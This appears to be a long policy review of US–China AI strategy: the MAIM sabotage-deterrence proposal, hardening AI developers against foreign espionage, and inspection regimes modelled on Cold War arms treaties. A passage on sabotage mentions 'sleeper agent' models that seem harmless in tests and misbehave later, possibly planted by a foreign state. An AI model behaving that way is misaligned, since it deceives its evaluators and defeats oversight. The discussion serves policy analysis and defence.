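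Mazarr quotes Rehman and colleagues, who fear that both sides would examine each other's research "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses nuclear logic, because it requires both sides to be ready to strike first. The leading country might also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider states that might fight to deny AGI to a rival, as well as states that might fight to secure its advantages for themselves.

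Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries the danger of mistaken attacks, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would reduce this danger by giving states agreed steps and more information. This is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for the rivalry, but it is less convincing as an answer to Mazarr, because an official policy of sabotage would require governments to maintain the means to attack at short notice, and their rivals would know it. Research on cyber escalation may help to show whether the harm from those preparations would outweigh the benefit of the agreed steps.

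### Delaney's three claims

Delaney went further than the other critics by rebuilding the argument so that readers could disagree with a particular part of it. His essay came after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply and takes account of it. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China might attack, and he makes three claims:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States develops superintelligence.
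2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months.
3. If China does that, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Together they support his forecast that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. Whether governments should welcome that outcome also depends on how good a future shared with China would be.

Delaney doubts the first claim mainly because nuclear weapons are very hard to neutralise. Even a superintelligence might leave dozens of Chinese warheads working, enough to make an American attack unattractive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a longer version of this argument by the political scientist James Fearon. He points out that no country could rehearse destroying another's arsenal under real conditions, and that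 the defender could keep changing its decoys, routines and delivery methods. He argues that a state with a vastly better economy and army still could not safely invade a nuclear power, and he doubts that it could even coerce North Korea.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who fear for nuclear deterrence, say that no country can base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. Fearon is writing about AGI, which is less powerful than the AI they have in mind, so their arguments are partly about different systems. Fearon's case is more detailed, but Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, argues in the same volume that political leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. A Chinese government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent could still attack.

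The Chinese government's expectations are hard to know. Delaney says that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, American progress could surprise them. He also notes that excellent spies would not solve the whole problem, because predicting a new technology's effects is harder than tracking its progress. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not see a moment of great strategic disadvantage approaching. In September 2026 the state security minister issued a warning about American AI, which suggests that official concern has since grown.

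The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because China might prefer to stay close behind. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which Beijing lets American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steals or copies the results, and tries to make better use of them. Attacking the companies would then be counterproductive. China might also fear the American response. Delaney notes that China apparently has no missiles that could reach American data centres and be recognised by the United States as non-nuclear. American commanders might therefore mistake a missile strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war.

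Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to sabotage to change, which is plausible for cyberattacks because states already carry them out against each other. Attitudes to missile strikes would have to change enormously, although Delaney thinks that strikes would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. A commenter on his essay gave a 95% chance that China would use the milder forms of sabotage and only a 20% chance that it would strike directly. These numbers are guesses, but the distinction is sensible. Mild sabotage could be common and still not cause the six months of delay that Delaney requires.

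On the third claim, the United States might repair the damage and continue. It might doubt that China would go further, since China has issued many "final warnings" with little result. Giving way could also look weak at home. Delaney counters that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that the government could present a slowdown as its own decision, made for safety reasons.

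Hendrycks and Khoja say little about what would happen if a country neither stopped nor negotiated. They write that other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Those steps would presumably include physical attacks, since milder sabotage would already have failed. The critics' fear of war is most reasonable at this point, and the reply does little to relieve it.

Delaney's figures allow a rough estimate of this danger. His 25% is the chance that all three claims hold and the United States backs down. His figures also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would end in war and others in a long exchange of sabotage like the one in the tabletop exercises. In the remaining 58% of cases, China either does not expect disempowerment or expects it but does not cause a serious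 delay.

Delaney recognises that the second and third figures also influence each other. If the United States convinced China that it would fight, and both probabilities fell to 30%, the chance that the United States backs down after serious sabotage would drop to about 6%. The chance that it stands firm would be about 15%, hardly lower than before. With these invented numbers, a threat of retaliation would save the American project more often than it would prevent a confrontation.

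### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

Some critics have since proposed their own strategies. Mazarr proposes a plan he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", modelled on the guaranteed retaliation of the Cold War. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also keep up with the other in AI, learn as much as it could about the other's progress, and make its own AI industry and infrastructure better able to survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with better ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to get the United States through the period without a disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

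Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option without endorsing it. The United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, protect its AI projects and make it hard for China to learn how advanced they are. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

Hendrycks and Khoja had already objected to strategies of this kind. They think a heavily protected race that nobody could see into would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". The objection has some force against Mazarr, who wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each side would know less about the other. The promise of restraint in his plan would also be hard to rely on in a crisis, and he admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises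 to be enough. But his plan requires less knowledge of the rival than MAIM does. A government has less need to know exactly what its rival is doing if it expects its own projects and weapons to survive an attack, and it has no deadline for finding out if it does not plan to strike first.

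## The view that developers should be closed to foreign spies

Most of the debate over MAIM is based on the assumption that a capable foreign state can spy on AI companies. Security researchers at RAND, several former American officials and the developers themselves think the companies should be much better at keeping spies out. Making a project more difficult to spy on or damage is known as hardening. Its advocates mostly treat espionage as a security problem and say little about deterrence, but the hardening they want would remove the access that MAIM depends on.

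### The case for hardening

A developer can build safeguards into the models it sells, or decide not to sell a model. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. A thief who copied the weights could still have used the model without restrictions. In *After Mythos*, a memo on next steps for the American government, Rosen and Covino see the model as part of a longer trend and expect threats in biology to follow. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that theft of the most capable internal models could lead to faster cyberattacks or new pandemics.

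Developers now hold other dangerous secrets. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an adversary who stole those discoveries could in theory read huge amounts of sensitive Western data. This risk gives the American government a reason to protect the companies even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

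Theft also threatens a lead in AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the spread of algorithmic insights could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to establish. They consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model, because the benefits carry over to later models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. That figure covers every industry, so it is weak evidence of AI developers' losses.

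The remaining reason is sabotage. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calls America's most advanced AI research "critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage". The Cipher Brief article expresses particular concern about tampering that nobody notices. Researchers have made "sleeper agent" models that seem harmless in tests and misbehave later, and the article warns that China could do something similar to AI systems meant for American infrastructure or defence. The sabotage in the MAIM argument is supposed to delay a project, whereas a developer that did not know about this tampering would continue at full speed with a model it should not trust.

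### What they want companies and governments to do

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic. She wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. She also wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and expert help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, says the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Both spoke to the *Financial Times*, whose report Mehta (2026) summarises in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

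Neuberger also thinks the developers' spending on security doesn't match how gravely they talk about risk. Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. According to Faisal, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier developer, including itself, had good enough security for models as capable as Anthropic's, and that it was investing heavily to reach that level.

RAND's central principle for protecting algorithmic insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret work so that each person sees only the part they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party. Compartmentalisation limits the damage because even a planted employee should be able to learn only one part of the work.

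The companies could do much of this voluntarily, but competition gives each of them a reason to put it off. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, looked at how seven American security regimes work, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up those regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The RAND team then worked out four options for AI:

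| Option | Developers covered | Means of enforcement | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All that make high-risk models | A new law, with inspections, penalties and power to suspend operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those that want federal business | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Those that join | Loss of certification and public disclosure | Medium to low | Low |
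| Voluntary collaboration | Those that take part | None | Low | Low |

The first option would create a new institute within the Department of Commerce. Government specialists would test developers' defences by trying to break in, and developers would have to register their models and submit security plans. The fourth option would give companies more access to government break-in tests and staff vetting, but using them would be voluntary.

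Mitch and colleagues do not favor one option. They say the choice depends mainly on how dangerous policymakers think AI will become. But the three voluntary options share a serious weakness against Chinese intelligence, because a foreign intelligence service does not need to get into every frontier developer and can concentrate on one that has not joined.

Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he said that strengthening existing channels for sharing information would be faster and more effective than creating new ones. He asked for clear guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust law, but took no position on specific policies. He also warned about distillation, which hardening does little to prevent because it needs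 no break-in.

Government help may be less useful than Rosen hopes. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Closer government involvement can also be hard for outsiders to judge. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the news site Axios has compared the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

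### What the developers were doing in November 2026

That month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and was closing off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Constantin (2026), summarising the newspaper's findings in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, writes that OpenAI kept its private meeting rooms apart from those open to visitors, that an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years ran its corporate security, and that a former head of the NSA sat on its board. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) adds that OpenAI was training staff in counterintelligence, including how to recognise a "honeypot", a spy who uses romance or sex to get secrets.

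Anthropic had recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it vetted employees strictly and controlled who could see what. In a filing before its stock market listing, it said it had received job applications from people using false identities and expected more. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might put pressure on existing employees. Meta kept its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff could not enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed permission to visit.

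Hiring figures show the same trend. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI went from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and the chip company Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Reuters and Ma, 2026) takes these numbers from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. A former Secret Service agent told Reuters that the companies wanted more experienced people than they could find.

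Much of this account comes from unnamed sources and the companies' descriptions of themselves, and it doesn't show how well any of the measures work. Most of the measures are aimed at human spies, which is a sensible priority because the experts RAND consulted thought that even weak attackers could plausibly get secrets through people. But measures such as turnstiles don't stop hackers in other countries. The companies may be doing just as much against hackers and have better reasons to keep that work secret.

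### What hardening would cost

Basic security is fairly cheap. In RAND's scheme for protecting algorithmic insights, security levels 1 and 2 (SL1 and SL2) consist mostly of ordinary good practice. SL3 adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme for detecting disloyal or careless employees, like those of a defence contractor.

Under SL4 and SL5, researchers at AI companies would need government-standard vetting and would face limits on travel and communication. At SL5 they could not work on the protected insights from home, and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments, a particular problem in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The special buildings and staff clearances could take years to arrange. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who generally accepted that strong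 security was needed and would be expensive, but disagreed sharply about whether the protection was worth it.

Some invented numbers help to show when it would be. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and there is a 50% chance that the rival will steal enough over the next year to catch up completely. The expected loss is three months of lead. If hardening prevented the theft but slowed research by a fraction s, the developer would lose 12s months of progress over the year. Hardening would protect its lead as long as

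12s < 0.5 × 6

so the slowdown would have to be less than 25%. If the chance of theft were only 10%, the slowdown would have to be less than 5%. This calculation counts only the lead. Someone who fears what a thief would do with the model should accept a larger slowdown, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome one.

An American developer that tightens its security alone falls behind its domestic competitors. Compulsory national standards would solve that problem by slowing all of them, but would not slow Chinese developers.

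Hardening would also make AI research less open. Scientists elsewhere would learn less from the leading companies, and outside researchers would find it harder to get access to models to check whether they are safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no general position on which insights companies should keep secret, since publishing some could advance science and have other benefits.

The burden would fall most heavily on foreign employees. In October 2026, after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, the conservative website Hot Air published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). The headline shows that people are suspicious of foreign staff, but it is not evidence that the suspicion is justified. American developers rely heavily on researchers born abroad, many of them in China. American security clearances generally require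 citizenship, so government-standard vetting could shut loyal non-citizens out of the most important work. Compartmentalisation is fairer in this respect because it limits what any employee can give away, wherever they were born.

### The disagreement with MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". If nobody could disable a project, the threat of sabotage would no longer deter anyone. They also take hardening as confirmation of belligerent intentions when a state also refuses to negotiate or be transparent.

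Hardening alone is much weaker evidence of a bid for dominance. A developer has good reasons to keep out criminals and competitors even if it doesn't seek dominance, and if every developer hardens, a rival learns little from seeing one of them do it. The Chinese government is unlikely to be alarmed by turnstiles at OpenAI. SL5 would be more alarming, because a group of vetted scientists living and working at an isolated, shielded site would look a lot like a secret weapons programme. Such a site could also take years to build, so a frightened rival might decide to attack before it was finished.

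MAIM may encourage the hardening that its authors warn against, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to protect itself. Hendrycks and Khoja count the resulting slowdown in research as an advantage, but the protection may remain after the slowdown ends. Rivals could then be left with only missile strikes, the danger that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warned about.

Supporters of hardening can reply that weak security also invites attack. As Mazarr argues in his alternative to MAIM, a state has less need to act early if it expects its own projects to survive. Delaney's point about theft supports the opposite conclusion, since China might fall far enough behind to consider sabotage if it could no longer steal American models. Which effect is larger probably depends on how far apart the two countries are. If China could keep up on its own, better American security would give it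 little new reason to attack.

A compromise would be to keep out thieves and criminals while leaving rival governments able to watch. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, treats this as possible, since it advises tolerating only superpowers' spies. A developer following this advice would aim for about SL3 on RAND's scale, roughly where the security assessments reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic.

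People who want developers closed to foreign spies have two good reasons to reject this compromise. First, a foreign service that can read a company's plans may also be able to copy its models, and a stolen model may not stay with the government that stole it. Second, the gap between what criminals and states can do is narrowing. Meserole told Congress that relatively unsophisticated criminals already use AI to develop and sell ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Defences that stop a criminal gang today may not stop the same gang once it has next year's models.

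Deciding what to protect may work better than deciding whom to keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its insights. Foreign spies would then find it hard to steal a finished model but could still follow the company's progress. However, the company could not easily hide its methods while leaving its progress visible, because its staff discuss both in the same messages and meetings. This approach also would not settle the argument about sabotage, because MAIM depends on frontier projects remaining easy to disrupt, and no company would choose to leave itself open to sabotage.

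Arnold wants military-grade security for high-risk models, but Hendrycks and Khoja also cite him as warning that it is destabilising when states cannot see each other's AI development. Both concerns are reasonable. A government can act on both only if its rivals can see what it is doing without breaking in, so some people look for ways to reassure rivals that don't rely on spying.

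## The view that agreed inspection should replace spying

Verification means agreed ways for each side to check that the other keeps a commitment. Its supporters accept that rival governments need to know about each other's AI projects. But they think that spying gives an unreliable picture and that the victim can too easily mistake it for preparation for an attack.

### Why spying is a poor foundation

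Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Governments could leave companies mostly alone, or the United States could race for control of AI worldwide. Rivals could hold each other back by threatening sabotage, as under MAIM. Or countries could jointly build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, which Barnett and Scher call an "Off Switch", and eventually use it. They rate the risks of each:

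| Future | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which favours a halt, so the ratings are weak evidence. Their reasoning about stability is more useful. They argue that a threat of sabotage works only if governments can detect and respond to a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI:

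detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose breakout takes nine months and a response takes three. The rival then has to detect the project within six months, and a government that relies on spies may not know whether it can. That uncertainty gives it a reason to attack early. Inspection could shorten the detection time, and limits on chips could lengthen the breakout time. Barnett and Scher compare such limits to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed some of their own warships.

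They also warn that if AIs that can automate AI research already exist, breakout could be very quick even with limited computing power. Countries might have to delete those AIs, but an inspector who watches someone delete a file cannot be sure that no other copy exists. This problem has grown since 2025, as developers have automated more of their research.

Inspection is also less provocative. An inspector who arrives by agreement causes much less alarm than an intruder who might be a saboteur.

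### What inspection could confirm, and what it would reveal

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four checks:

1. The developer trained and used its declared models in the way it claims.
2. Those models, and their data and code, comply with the agreed rules.
3. The developer has accounted for all the computing done in known data centres.
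4. Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

Spies can sometimes prove that a rival is breaking a rule, but they can rarely prove that it is complying. A stolen memo might reveal a forbidden training run, but if spies find no such memo, they may have looked in the wrong place. Inspectors can instead check how the chips were used. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm that permitted work used 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are equivalent to running about 280 chips all month, far too few for a frontier training run.

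The fourth check is harder, and a careful cheater will exploit whichever check is weakest. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the cheater will build a hidden site and face a 30% risk of being caught. Better cameras at the declared sites would not raise that risk. Three independent ways of finding hidden sites, each with a 30% chance of success, would raise it to about 66%, because the chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or 34%. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent layers of verification.

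Inspection would show each side where its rival's large data centres are, how many chips they hold and roughly what the chips do. Some researchers would have to give interviews. Developers might also have to let a device check their code, data and models, which supporters of hardening want to protect. An inspector who could copy model weights would defeat the purpose of expensive security, so most proposals try to check compliance without showing the secrets to a person.

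### The main proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete draft agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover training models like those already available in early 2025. Governments that wanted milder limits could use many of the same checks.

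**Declared data centres** would give inspectors a list of places to check. The draft requires anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower training limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

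**Chip location checks** would test whether the list is complete. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use and their own intelligence. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them. China's growing chip industry weakens this check, since chips made and sold within China leave fewer records abroad.

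**On-site inspection** would establish what the declared chips are doing, mainly to distinguish running existing models, which the draft allows, from training more powerful ones. Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and could rerun some of the declared work to check it against the operator's description. If they still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data-centre entrances as highly feasible in under two years, partly because the fences and cameras already exist. Monitoring the entrances would show whether anyone had moved the chips, but would reveal little about what they were computing.

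**AI inspectors** might solve the problem of secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine a project's code and commands on site, then issue only a "simple compliance verdict". The two sides could erase the AI's memory after each visit, so unlike a human inspector, it would not remember valuable secrets. The host would have to be certain that the AI revealed nothing beyond the verdict, and the visitors that the host had not tampered with it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative.

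Much of the technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They expect that a determined state could evade all three until researchers have done substantial further work. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group of cheaters.

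Inspection would not replace spying completely, because the proposed checks include national intelligence. Even Scher and colleagues, who want an international body to coordinate the checks, expect the United States and China to keep verifying compliance independently. An inspection agreement could also protect some kinds of intelligence gathering, as the first major agreements to limit nuclear arsenals did during the Cold War.

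### What the Cold War agreements protected

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for defences against long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspectors on the ground. Each country would instead monitor the other with its "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means of monitoring or to impede monitoring through deliberate concealment. A joint commission met to discuss doubts about compliance.

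This worked partly because missile silos and large radars take years to build and are visible from space. Satellites cannot damage what they photograph, so tolerating them did little harm, and each side knew that the other could retaliate if it interfered with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, after six years of argument.

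AI powers could easily make the same promise about satellites that photograph data centres, but extending it to hackers would be much harder. The 1972 agreements protected only monitoring consistent with international law, and neither country promised to tolerate spies in its offices. Hackers, unlike satellites, may also be able to do damage.

The promise about concealment may be more useful for AI. Barnett and Scher suggest banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They think early agreements to avoid secrecy may be critical because countries will otherwise suspect each other of running undetectable projects. Hendrycks and colleagues take a different lesson from the ABM Treaty. They see the way it kept both countries vulnerable to retaliation as a model for an agreement not to fortify data centres.

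The Open Skies Treaty went further by requiring members to let observers fly over their territory. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet leadership rejected it as a licence to spy. Countries signed the treaty in 1992, and it took effect ten years later. Each member had to accept a quota of unarmed flights at 72 hours' notice. The host could examine the aircraft beforehand and put its own people on board. The treaty limited cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck, and any member could obtain copies of the pictures.

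These rules made the flights acceptable because the host knew roughly how much the visitors could learn. An AI inspector that gives only a verdict would limit software inspections in the same way. The treaty was less useful for discovering secrets, since American and Russian satellites could already see a great deal. But it gave members without good satellites evidence of their own. It also depended on goodwill. The United States complained that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and gave this as a reason for leaving.

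The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent for inspecting data centres. It allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of a former missile factory for up to 13 years. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not go inside the factory. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 cameras worldwide.

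Inspectors would learn much less from watching the gates of a data centre than those of a missile factory. They can recognise a missile as it leaves the factory, but a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a new model without anything passing through its gates. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor the computing itself, more or less continuously.

Better training methods also make old limits obsolete. If they cut the computing a project needs by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a project that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 12 in four years (1,000 / 3⁴), fewer than the draft would make anyone declare. Missile treaties never faced this problem, because the missile needed for a given range does not shrink by two-thirds every year. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens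 of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make it easier to monitor, but limits on research would be harder to enforce than limits on buildings.

### Whether agreements need a threat behind them

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will break AI treaties "without the threat of force". Armed forces want many of the capabilities that a treaty would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing to develop them in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give each side the leverage to demand inspections.

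Abecassis considers this plan circular. To avoid this problem, he proposes in his essay for MIRI drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments can observe both fairly well without inspectors, but an early line would also delay some useful AI.

The Cold War agreements suggest that states can accept monitoring without being threatened with sabotage, since neither the 1972 agreements nor Open Skies depended on a threat to attack missile silos. But the superpowers signed the 1972 agreements partly out of self-interest. Both feared an expensive arms race, and the American missile defence programme gave Moscow a reason to bargain. An AI race that looked dangerous to both sides could have a similar effect. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated fairly soon after the Cuban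 Missile Crisis. Scher and colleagues would also reward countries that joined an agreement by letting them buy AI chips and keep using them under supervision.

If a country cheats, the draft agreement starts with diplomacy and sanctions but lets members go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that countries in such an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. Supporters of inspection therefore still keep the threat of sabotage, but they want inspection to come first so that governments act on evidence they can show to others. That should make mistaken attacks less likely, but an attack on a nuclear power would still be extremely dangerous.

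Official talks have not reached this point. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides plan to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building measures of this sort, and the two governments agreed to these without any publicly known threat of sabotage. But neither measure requires a country to open its data centres to the other.

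When the presidents met in Shenzhen that November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The American treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would be even harder to verify than a limit on training, because an inspector would have to know how each country's armed forces make their decisions.

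## How exposed are AI developers to foreign states?

Each of these views depends on a guess about how easily a foreign intelligence service could break into a frontier AI developer. MAIM works only if breaking in is fairly easy, and people who want developers to strengthen their security are alarmed because they think it is. The public evidence consists of a few security assessments, which mostly agree, and the known incidents, which look surprisingly mild.

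### Security assessments

Most later assessments build on RAND's 2024 report on model weights. The researchers listed 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal them, whether by hacking, by physical entry or through people. They then estimated how feasible each would be for the five classes of attacker that correspond to SL1 to SL5, relying heavily on the judgement of security experts.

A developer has to defend against all 38 kinds of attack on the list, because a thief needs only one that works. A company with excellent defences against 37 of them might still be easy to steal from, and spending more on those 37 would not help much.

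These were expert opinions, however. RAND did not try to break into any systems, and career security specialists may overrate attackers. The study also described the attackers of 2024, when AI models were much less capable at hacking than they are now.

*Responsible scaling policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's safety policy, cites RAND's 2024 report as finding that robust protection against states, the top level of RAND's scale, was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community. Anthropic used this finding to explain why it might be unable to meet its own higher security requirements alone. The judgement came from outside Anthropic, which, like any company, has an interest in believing that a costly requirement is impossible.

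The Washington Times (2024) reported a harsher assessment in June 2024 by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies. After meeting insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers, its researchers concluded that some of the leading companies had very poor protection against espionage. Employees who agree to such meetings are probably more worried about security than their colleagues, so the finding may be somewhat too bleak.

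In the most recent ratings, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. SL3 is roughly enough to stop criminal gangs but not the leading cyber powers. Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* report (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier developers at about SL3, although it may rely on some of the same experts.

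According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can't see most of a company's defences and could easily be wrong about whether it is at SL3 or slightly below. But an outsider also can't see most of the weaknesses, so the true level could be lower or higher than RAND's assessment. The objection hardly affects the main question, because Anthropic itself does not claim to be able to stop a determined state.

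Its risk reports are explicit about this. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its protections for its more capable models were meant to stop most attackers from stealing the weights, including criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It put three groups "out of scope":

- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new combinations of attacks or by recruiting an insider
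- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state
- sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defines by their access to the systems that process model weights

The last exclusion may help explain the ratings. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by what the person can access, so the term could include an ordinary employee with the right permissions and a grudge. A company that does not promise to stop such a person would fall a little short of SL3, even if its defences against outside criminals were excellent.

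Anthropic kept the exclusion for state attackers in its next risk report, published in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, highlights three reasons the company gave for expecting the problem to get harder. Developers are adding computing power from many providers, some with weaker security than others. AI is improving faster than defences are. And as developers make it harder to copy their models by legitimate-looking means, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Anthropic's report lists ten security controls, but the public version leaves out the caveats on six of them. Withholding the caveats is sensible security, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work or verifying the company's account.

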